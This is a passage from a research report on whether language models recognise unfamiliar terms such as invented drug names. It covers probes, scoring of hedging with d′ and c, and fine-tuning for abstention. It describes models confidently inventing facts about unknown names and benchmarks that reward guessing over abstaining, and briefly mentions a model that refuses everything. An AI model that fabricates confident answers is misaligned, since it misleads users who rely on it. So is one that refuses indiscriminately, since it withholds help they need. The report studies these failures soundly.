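How a word is split into tokens can also determine whether the model recognises it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split single-token words, which leaves the model's exposure to each word unchanged. Llama-2 treated "ad" and "vanced" much like the whole word "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", as though the "d" had started a new word. A probe on an early layer distinguished the most successful fifth of splits from the least successful fifth with an AUROC of 0.94.

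A bad split can therefore keep a model from recognizing a familiar word. But the tokenizer would not normally produce these splits, so the model has had little training on them, whereas a drug name is usually split into the same few pieces. The method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't be used on most rare technical terms.

### Directions for known and unknown names

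A model could combine the pieces of a name and still have no facts about it. To look for signs of this, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few simpler parts:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, a pattern of numbers that can be added to an activation. The strength $a_j(x)$ measures how much of that pattern is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises the number of strengths above zero, so only a few of the thousands of directions are active at once. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can identify, such as text about undisclosed information.

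Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

They scored each direction by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones. For example, a direction active on 90% of unknown films and 10% of known films would score 0.8. They then picked the direction with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, so it had to work for all of them. They found a direction for known names in the same way.

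The best directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the direction for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are slightly altered famous names. The directions for unknown names were also more often active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

The group then changed the strength of these directions in the chat versions of the models. Strengthening the unknown direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known direction reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

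These additions were about twice the size of the activations they changed, so they show what effects the directions can have but not how much they normally affect the model. The group got better evidence of that by removing the unknown direction from the smaller model altogether. The model then refused far less often, which suggests that its ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

The same model did poorly when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, leaning towards "Yes" even for unknown names. A pharmacist who asks a model whether it knows tiopronin may therefore get a less reliable answer than she could get from its activations.

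### Declining by default

In the Anthropic study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, answers a question. They broke the model's activity into features, which are similar to the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and mapped how the features affect one another.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. Features associated with being unable to answer appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features that respond to known names suppress these default features, and the model answers "Basketball". Training the model to act as an assistant seems to have created this default. When the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the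 sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball".

Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. Strengthening the known-name features made the model name a random sport for Batkin, and weakening them for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be large. The group concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism, and reported that its method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

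The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but knows little about it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer. A familiar drug name could cause the same error if the question were about an obscure side effect.

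### Could a familiar ending cause false recognition?

An invented drug name might activate these features too. This is a hypothesis, since none of these experiments used drug names. The model would combine the pieces of dimicillin at the last piece, where the ending -cillin contributes information about the drug's class, as Mo and colleagues found by patching activations. If the result were similar enough to the representations of ampicillin and amoxicillin, the known-name features could respond and switch off the model's tendency to decline. This mistake would occur earlier than the one with Karpathy, because the name itself would be new to the model.

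Kaplan and colleagues' classifier mistook some nonsense strings for words when the strings shared pieces with real words. They also found that Llama-2 mapped about 40% of misspelled words to the correct word in its best layers. This helps with typing errors, but the same process could map dimicillin to a real penicillin. That would be consistent with the many replies in which models presented an invented drug as another name for an existing medicine.

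Other evidence points against it. The unknown direction was still active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", even though both consist almost entirely of familiar pieces. The classifier also did better on a published set of plausible-looking nonwords than on the shuffled pieces. A model may well detect that dimicillin is unfamiliar, still infer its drug class from the ending, and answer because nothing in its training taught it to say that the term is unfamiliar.

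An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by measuring the known and unknown directions for ampicillin, dimicillin, dimiglimto and tiopronin. If the ending causes false recognition, dimicillin should look more familiar than dimiglimto, and weakening the known direction should make the model more likely to decline to answer. It would be worrying if dimicillin looked more familiar than tiopronin, because a warning based on the signal would then flag the real drug and miss the invented one.

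### Medical jargon in two Llama models

Medical training might make false recognition more likely, since Meditron accepted more invented drug names than the model it was built from. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. The models chose the definition of a term in a patient's record, such as "hydromyelia", from five options. In a second task, they judged whether a term was jargon, meaning that a layperson probably wouldn't understand it.

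| Task | Blind guessing | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Jargon or not | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The difference in the first task is small enough to be chance. In the second task, UltraMedical misclassified 368 terms that Instruct got right, and 367 of these were ordinary terms that it called jargon. Its errors included "tablet" and "addiction". It was also more overconfident than Instruct in both tasks.

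The labels may exaggerate this bias. All the terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words as hard for readers with a seventh-grade education. A program then relabelled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to an everyday one. Some of the words that were counted as errors because UltraMedical called them jargon may really be hard for a layperson.

Keng and Sun also measured how much each part of the network contributed directly to the answers. The two models relied on largely the same parts for both tasks, but some that favoured the answer "jargon" had more influence in UltraMedical. Reducing the influence of such parts raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. The further training seems to have amplified an existing tendency more than it added a new one, although the method doesn't measure effects that pass through later layers.

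These results do not directly support the hypothesis about familiar endings. The test contained no invented terms, and a term that is jargon to a patient can be thoroughly familiar to the model. "Tablet" has no misleading medical ending, so UltraMedical was probably responding to the clinical context. At most, the results are consistent with medical training making a model more likely to treat a word as medical vocabulary. Even that is uncertain, because the study compared only one pair of models and could not separate the effect of the medical text from other features of the training.

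In the Instruct model, nine parts of the network were among the 50 best at identifying jargon in both medicine and materials science, but not among the 50 best on general yes-or-no questions. The strongest scored 77% by itself on materials science and 56% on medicine. Some of what the model uses to identify jargon therefore seems to carry over between fields, but unevenly.

### Reading familiarity before the answer

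Probes can also test for familiarity before the model writes anything. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one sentence who or what a given name referred to. There were four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), each with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

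Besides training probes, Brzezinka used two measures that need no training examples. Both describe how far a layer's activity is concentrated in a few neurons, the units that produce its numbers. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, its share of the activity is

$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

and one of the measures is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$. If four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. If one neuron does everything, it is 1.

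The table shows results for athletes, using the better of the two measures in each case. The last column gives the number of famous athletes for whom all five of a model's sampled answers were correct under a strict standard.

| Model size | Famous vs invented (AUROC) | Famous vs obscure (AUROC) | Obscure vs invented (AUROC) | Famous athletes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 |
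| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 |

Brzezinka picked the best layer for each result, so scores of up to about 0.70 could arise by chance. The scores in the first two columns are far higher. The comparison of famous and obscure names is more important because all of these names are real, so the measures cannot just be detecting something odd about invented strings. Name length does not explain the results either, since the number of tokens in a name separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68.

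The signal separated obscure names from invented ones less well. This is desirable, because a model that has learned nothing about either should treat both as unfamiliar.

Brzezinka also trained probes on one type of name and tested them on another, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The large drops all involved cities, for which the prompt asked "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers identified known cities almost perfectly, while those trained on cities scored 0.82 to 0.98 on writers. A probe may therefore fail on a new subject partly because the question is phrased differently.

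In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used the Pythia models. These models' training text is public, so the researchers could check how often names appeared in it. In the samples they checked, real names typically appeared between about 100 and 2,000 times, depending on the subject, and made-up names between zero and two times. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes distinguished real names from made-up ones with an AUROC above 0.90.

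These tests mostly compare famous names with obscure ones. A drug mentioned in a few dozen documents would fall between the two groups, and a probe that separates them could still be unreliable for such a drug. Most of this research also uses athletes, films, cities and other names with encyclopaedia entries. A probe that transfers from writers to cities could plausibly transfer to drugs, but drug names share endings in a way that the names of cities and people do not. Catalogue codes differ even more, since the digits in HP:0001337 may never combine into anything like a word.

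A probe's result can also come from something simpler than hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that after a model has written its answer, ten simple features of the visible text match or beat probes on the activations. It also reports that rough automatic labels of which answers were correct could create a false signal that survived tests of transfer. For a probe used before the answer, the visible text is the question, including the name. For drug names, a fair comparison would be a classifier trained only on the spelling, because it could learn the endings without access to the model.

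### A readable signal may go unused

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the activations, not that the model uses it. For example, in 2,520 answers sampled from the Bielik models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedge. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged caution, but one sentence is enough to say that a name is unfamiliar.

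Srinivas and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested whether models become less specific when a name is unknown, for example by completing "was born in" with "a region in his country" instead of a named place. The models strongly preferred specific answers for both known and unknown names. The Pythia models only continue text and have no training as assistants, so their failure to give less specific answers for unknown names is less surprising than it would be in a chatbot.

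Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku did use their recognition signals to some extent, since changing the signals changed whether the models declined to answer. Developers had trained both models to decline some questions they could not answer, and that training may have made their replies depend on a signal that already existed. If so, the remaining problem for many models is to make their replies depend on the signal, which some training methods attempt directly.

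A developer could also read the signal with a separate program and add a warning to the reply, without changing the model. This requires access to the activations, which the pharmacist lacks when she uses a commercial chatbot. The warning would cover only unfamiliar names. The smallest Bielik model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost as well as the largest, yet it did not give five fully correct answers about any of them. Within the famous group, no measure consistently separated the athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong.

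## How to score hedging about obscure terms

A developer who adds warnings to a model's replies needs a score that shows whether the warnings help. Counting refusals on invented terms is not enough, because a model can score perfectly by refusing everything, as Gemma 2 27B did with medicines. Counting hedges has the same flaw, because a model that starts every reply with "I believe" hedges on every invented term, but the pharmacist learns nothing from it. Both counts need to be compared with the same counts on real terms, a method psychologists have long used to test people.

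### A test for people who claim too much

Some people say they have heard of things that do not exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked students to rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms from ten fields, such as fine arts and life sciences, on a scale from 0 (never heard of it) to 6. One in five of the items was invented. In the first study, 137 students rated 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones above 0.

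A claim to know a real item is a hit, and a claim to know an invented one is a false alarm. Earlier surveys had counted only false alarms. Paulhus and colleagues rejected that count because it often rises with the hit rate, so it confuses claiming too much with knowing a lot. They used both rates to calculate two separate numbers, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

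$H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. Two invented models show what the numbers mean.

| Model | Real terms it claims to know | Invented terms it claims to know | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |

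The models tell real terms from invented ones equally well and differ only in how readily they claim knowledge. Given 100 terms of each kind, A accepts 40 invented terms and disowns 10 real ones, while B accepts 10 and disowns 40. A test with only invented terms would rank B far ahead. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign of c, so that a high value means claiming more.)

The formulas assume that every term produces some familiarity and that the model claims to know a term when that familiarity passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the difference between the average familiarity of real terms and that of invented terms, measured in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A prompt that urges caution may raise the threshold without improving sensitivity, so the model rejects more real terms as well as more invented ones. Asking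 models to reason step by step about invented drug names seems to have worked partly by raising the threshold.

People also change their thresholds for claiming knowledge. When Paulhus and colleagues warned students that some items did not exist, the students claimed to know less. Students asked to make a good impression claimed more, despite the same warning.

Researchers dispute whether c reveals anything about a person's character. In a study of 704 adults, *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky found minimal support for it as a measure of misrepresentation. A test of language models can avoid this dispute because c only has to describe how readily a model claims knowledge.

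But the original questionnaire is too easy for models. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT scored perfectly on it twice, after which the researchers dropped it. The formula also fails for perfect scores, because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) mentions standard corrections for extreme rates. A common one adds half a claim to each count and one item to each total, so no false alarms in 100 becomes 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. This makes the result finite, but only harder items can separate two models that both score perfectly.

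The formula also assumes that familiarity varies as much among real terms as among invented ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a version that drops this assumption. If the variation differs, moving the threshold can change d′ even when the underlying signal stays the same. It is therefore safer to measure hits and false alarms at several thresholds, as Paulhus and colleagues did with the six possible cut-offs on their rating scale.

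### Facts that appear only once

d′ and c describe how a model behaves but not why it claims knowledge it lacks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts, one about the text a model learns from and one about the tests developers use afterwards.

The argument about text concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If many birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share seen once to estimate the share still unseen. When asked about a missing birthday, a base model (one trained only to predict text) has no basis for favoring one date over another. If it imitates its training text well, it will still usually name a date, because the text usually does, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

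If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that are the only one to answer their question, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. With $s=0.20$, $W=364$ and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each. The floor is then about 19%, minus $\delta$, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small in a base model.

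This argument fits catalogue codes well because they are arbitrary. It does not fit the class of a drug ending in -cillin, because a model can learn the pattern from the ending. The argument also does not imply that a model gets the once-seen facts wrong, since they serve only to estimate how many facts are missing. OLMo 2 did far better than chance on names seen once.

The floor also does not explain every invented fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models often invent book and article references even though most publications probably appear in several places. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

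A chatbot can avoid the minimum error rate by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never makes an error. This raises the question of why later training has not made chatbots more like this program.

### The price of a wrong answer

The second part of the explanation is that most tests give zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may choose the version that guesses.

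Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score of a guess is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

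Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right code for a symptom.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 |

The model should guess under ordinary scoring and abstain under the other three rules. (The 2025 paper misprints the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

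Scoring by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the prompt told the models to always guess, with no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Like the invented models A and B, the two differed much more in how readily they answered than in what they knew.

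The group then tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered accuracy for all four models (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the group stated a one-point penalty in the prompt, the same method raised every model's score.

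The models remained overconfident even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the double check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats sensitivity to risk as a shift in the threshold c. On that view, their thresholds moved in the right direction but not far enough.

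*AA-Omniscience*, which scores a wrong answer below an abstention, shows large differences between developers. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% in spring 2026, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the three is now its developer's newest model. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly and declined about 6%. As with false alarms, a model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

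The tests with invented terms showed that reasoning before answering does not reliably make a model abstain when it should. Jung and Gonen call abstention an open challenge, citing *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues.

### Objections to penalties

Kalai and colleagues argue that models will still need to abstain as they improve and gain web search, because some questions, such as those about an unpublished birthday, will remain unanswerable. They add that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. The same applies to questions about a drug name that does not exist.

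A harder objection to answer is that people do not state penalties when they ask questions. A pharmacist who asks about tiopronin will not add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. An evaluator could apply a hidden penalty suited to the situation, but would then have to judge how harmful each error is. A model that used a different estimate of the harm could lose points unfairly.

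The categories right, wrong and abstained are also crude, because a guess about the class of dimicillin that is clearly marked as a guess fits none of them well. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

The experiments show that scoring by accuracy favours guessing and can make a useful remedy look bad. The causal claim is still partly open because the experiments do not measure how much of today's models' guessing comes from developers choosing models by accuracy.

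### Whether hedging words have stable meanings

If "probably" always meant about 70% confidence and "possibly" about 40%, an evaluator could convert hedges into numbers and score them like percentages. The words would not need their usual meanings, as long as the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets.

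The researchers asked each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. The value of a hedge is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. The researchers scored the absence of a hedge the same way and ignored any hedge that a model used fewer than ten times.

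Within one dataset, the values were fairly stable. Values from the training questions differed from the model's confidence on the test questions by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Between datasets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29, so a table of values built from general-knowledge questions could be wrong for questions about drugs.

The values also varied little within a dataset. Their standard deviation was typically 8–29% of their average, depending on the model, although confidence in individual sentences covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A prompt telling the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty narrowed the spread further in all four models Liu and Cohan tried it on.

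The order of the markers seemed more reliable, with rank correlations between datasets of 0.68 or higher for most models. But much of this correlation came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

An evaluator should therefore record whether a reply hedges rather than rank "perhaps" against "possibly". Even this measure needs testing on obscure terms, because in replies that accepted the drug names they were given, hedges did not separate invented names from real ones. Liu and Cohan also measured confidence by how well a model's repeated answers agreed, but agreement can be high when the model keeps returning the same wrong code.

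### A proposed test

The following design is this report's proposal, not an established test. It varies four properties separately: how often a term appears in the training text, how many tokens it has, whether its form reveals its meaning, and whether it is a real term. Drug names are a good place to start because they cover most combinations of these properties.

| Group | Form reveals the class | Form reveals little |
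|---|---|---|
| Real and common | amoxicillin | aspirin |
| Real and rare | seliciclib | tiopronin |
| Real but absent from the training text | a newer drug with a class ending | a newer drug without one |
| Invented | dimicillin | dimiglimto |

Each of the eight cells would contain 50 names with few tokens and 50 with many, or 800 names in total. The evaluator has to count the tokens separately for each model because tokenizers differ. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for a set of 50 names and 7 for each row of 200.

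Invented names cannot be common in the training text, so existence and frequency can't vary fully independently. The group of real but absent drugs solves most of this problem, because they should be as unfamiliar to a model as the invented ones. If the model accepts the real names more often, probably either the invented names don't look like real drug names or the real ones were in the training text. Hoaxes such as bixonimania, which do appear in text, would need a small separate group.

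Evaluators can count exactly how often a term appears in the training text only for models whose training text is public, such as OLMo. For closed models, they would have to use rough counts from public text and choose drugs that got their names after the training cutoff.

The invented names must not sound invented. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) distinguishes names that do, such as Karvistan, from names that can be recognized as invented only with knowledge of the world. Jung and Gonen had two people rate the plausibility of their invented terms and found no significant difference from rare real terms. The proposed test would add a simple program trained only on spelling. If that program separates the real names from the invented ones as well as the model does, the model's result is not evidence of memory.

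The test would produce three separate scores.

The evaluator asks the model whether it recognises each drug name, then calculates d′ (how well its answers separate names in the training text from names that are not) and c (its bias towards answering yes or no). A yes counts as a hit if the name appears in the training text and as a false alarm if it does not, even when the drug is real. Asking again with a warning that some names are invented would show whether the warning improves d′ or only shifts c.

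The evaluator asks what the drug treats and how it works, stating a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. The evaluator scores facts that can be inferred from the ending of the drug's name separately from those that cannot. The replies could be graded by comparing them with a reference explanation, as *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023) did with each model's explanation of a real concept.

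The evaluator asks about a drug in ordinary language, without mentioning penalties. They record whether the reply hedges, whether the doubt concerns the name or a particular fact, and whether a false claim follows anyway. The hedging rate for unfamiliar drug names is meaningful only when compared with the rate for names the model knows.

Three possible replies to an ordinary question about dimicillin show why the scores should stay separate.

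| Reply | Claims to know the name | Unsupported fact | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dimicillin is a penicillin for chest infections." | yes | yes | none |
| "I'm not certain, but dimicillin treats chest infections." | yes | yes | yes, followed by a false claim |
| "I don't recognise dimicillin. Its ending suggests a penicillin." | no | no | yes, with the guess labelled |

A count of hedges would give the last two replies the same credit, although only the last is safe for the pharmacist to use.

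The design would also help separate the effects of rarity and tokenization, since rare names are usually split into more tokens. If d′ falls as names get rarer while the number of tokens stays the same, lack of exposure is the likely reason. If d′ falls as names of equal frequency are split into more tokens, the splitting probably matters too. The evaluator would need to keep the names private and replace them regularly.

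## Training models to admit that a term is unknown

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on thousands of questions with good answers. One example might ask what tiopronin is for and answer that it prevents kidney stones. If the model already learned this from its training text, the example trains it to recall the fact, but if it has never encountered tiopronin, the example trains it to answer confidently about a name it doesn't know. The person who writes the example can't tell which will happen, because that depends on what the model has already learned.

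### How fine-tuning can teach guessing

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which factual questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer. They gave the base model each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and took 17 answers from each prompt. They counted a question as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions.

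The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the others, and its accuracy on separate test questions fell as it memorised those answers. When half of the training examples were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point and 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and on the facts that the base model had known best it fell from 96% to 56%. Leaving out the unknown examples prevented most of the decline.

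Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions, meaning ones they could never answer. They proposed that a model learns a "blind guess", the response that works best across all the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples when the model ignores the question. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar example was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model moved towards choosing B and C about equally often.

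The group then fine-tuned the model on three versions of a trivia set. The first gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second gave "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar examples, and the model increasingly replied "I don't know" to less familiar test questions instead of answering wrongly. The third had just as many "I don't know" answers, but the group assigned them without regard to familiarity, and the model's abstentions were unrelated to familiarity. The model therefore learned to abstain selectively because of which examples had the "I don't know" label, rather than how many.

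Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's own answers a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing at random among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when it lost none.

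Later work suggests that the lost answers have a separate cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen model which countries invented places belonged to. Some names blended real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. After the model was trained on a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 percentage points with the blended names and by at most 4 with the identifiers.

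The loss also grew as the new names more closely resembled real ones. With 10,000 new facts, it was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for names with some random pieces, and 10.3 for full blends. The group's explanation is that a network stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. A general habit of guessing would not explain the difference, because the model practised answering about unknown places equally often in every condition. But the test covered only facts the model already knew, so the result does not contradict the findings about unfamiliar questions.

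Drug names share endings by design, so training a model on many new penicillins could plausibly disrupt its recall of older ones. To prevent this, the group used self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new ones. The method protects existing knowledge but does not teach the model to abstain.

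### Relabelling what the model does not know

The simplest way to teach abstention is to test the model on the fine-tuning questions and change the answers to those it gets wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced an influential version with three steps:

1. The base model answers every question in the set once.
2. A program compares each reply with the correct answer. It adds "I am sure" to the example if they match and "I am unsure" if they do not, keeping the correct answer in both cases.
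3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples.

A variant that needs no answer key prompts the model with each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as unsure.

R-Tuning transferred to new subjects, though not reliably. Models trained on half of the subject areas in a set of factual questions were tested on the rest, and scored on how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 77 after R-Tuning and 64 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with R-Tuning, scoring 75 compared with 78 after ordinary fine-tuning.

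The models also refused 96–99% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 1–21% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) introduced this test, which touches on obscure vocabulary because the invented concepts include medicines as well as animals, foods and sports. The test also has a control set that puts real names into the same questions. But the 96–99% figure covers only the invented concepts, so it does not measure whether the models refuse selectively.

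Gekhman and colleagues tried a stricter relabelling, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With the training set in which half the questions were unknown, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and no longer fell with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. This trade-off suits a pharmacist who can look up what the model declines to answer, but the model still withholds some answers it could have given correctly.

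*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to single claims within longer answers. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a second model splits each example answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. If its answers do not support the claim often enough, or contradict it too often, the second model removes the claim from the example. If too little remains, the second model writes a refusal instead.

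Becker and colleagues also tested how unknown claims affect refusals. They built three training sets, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of factual claims in the ordinary answers that the base model already knew. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 times when all the claims were known, 13 times when half were and 4 times when none were. The unknown claims had almost cancelled the effect of the 302 refusals. The drop in refusals is very large, though the result comes from one small model and the sets also differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer.

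The Recall Rewrite results cover both halves of the test with invented concepts, unlike the R-Tuning figures. The published precision and recall imply the rates below, from which d′ can be calculated.

| Training | Refused invented concepts | Refused real concepts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44% | 12% | 1.04 |
| Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 1.05 |

Recall Rewrite lowered the model's threshold for refusing, so the model refused more invented concepts but was no better at telling them from real ones. On two related tests, d′ rose from 0.72 to 0.88 when invented nouns replaced random ones in ordinary questions, and fell from 1.37 to 1.12 for questions with false premises. The results do not separate medicines from the other categories, or rare real names from common ones.

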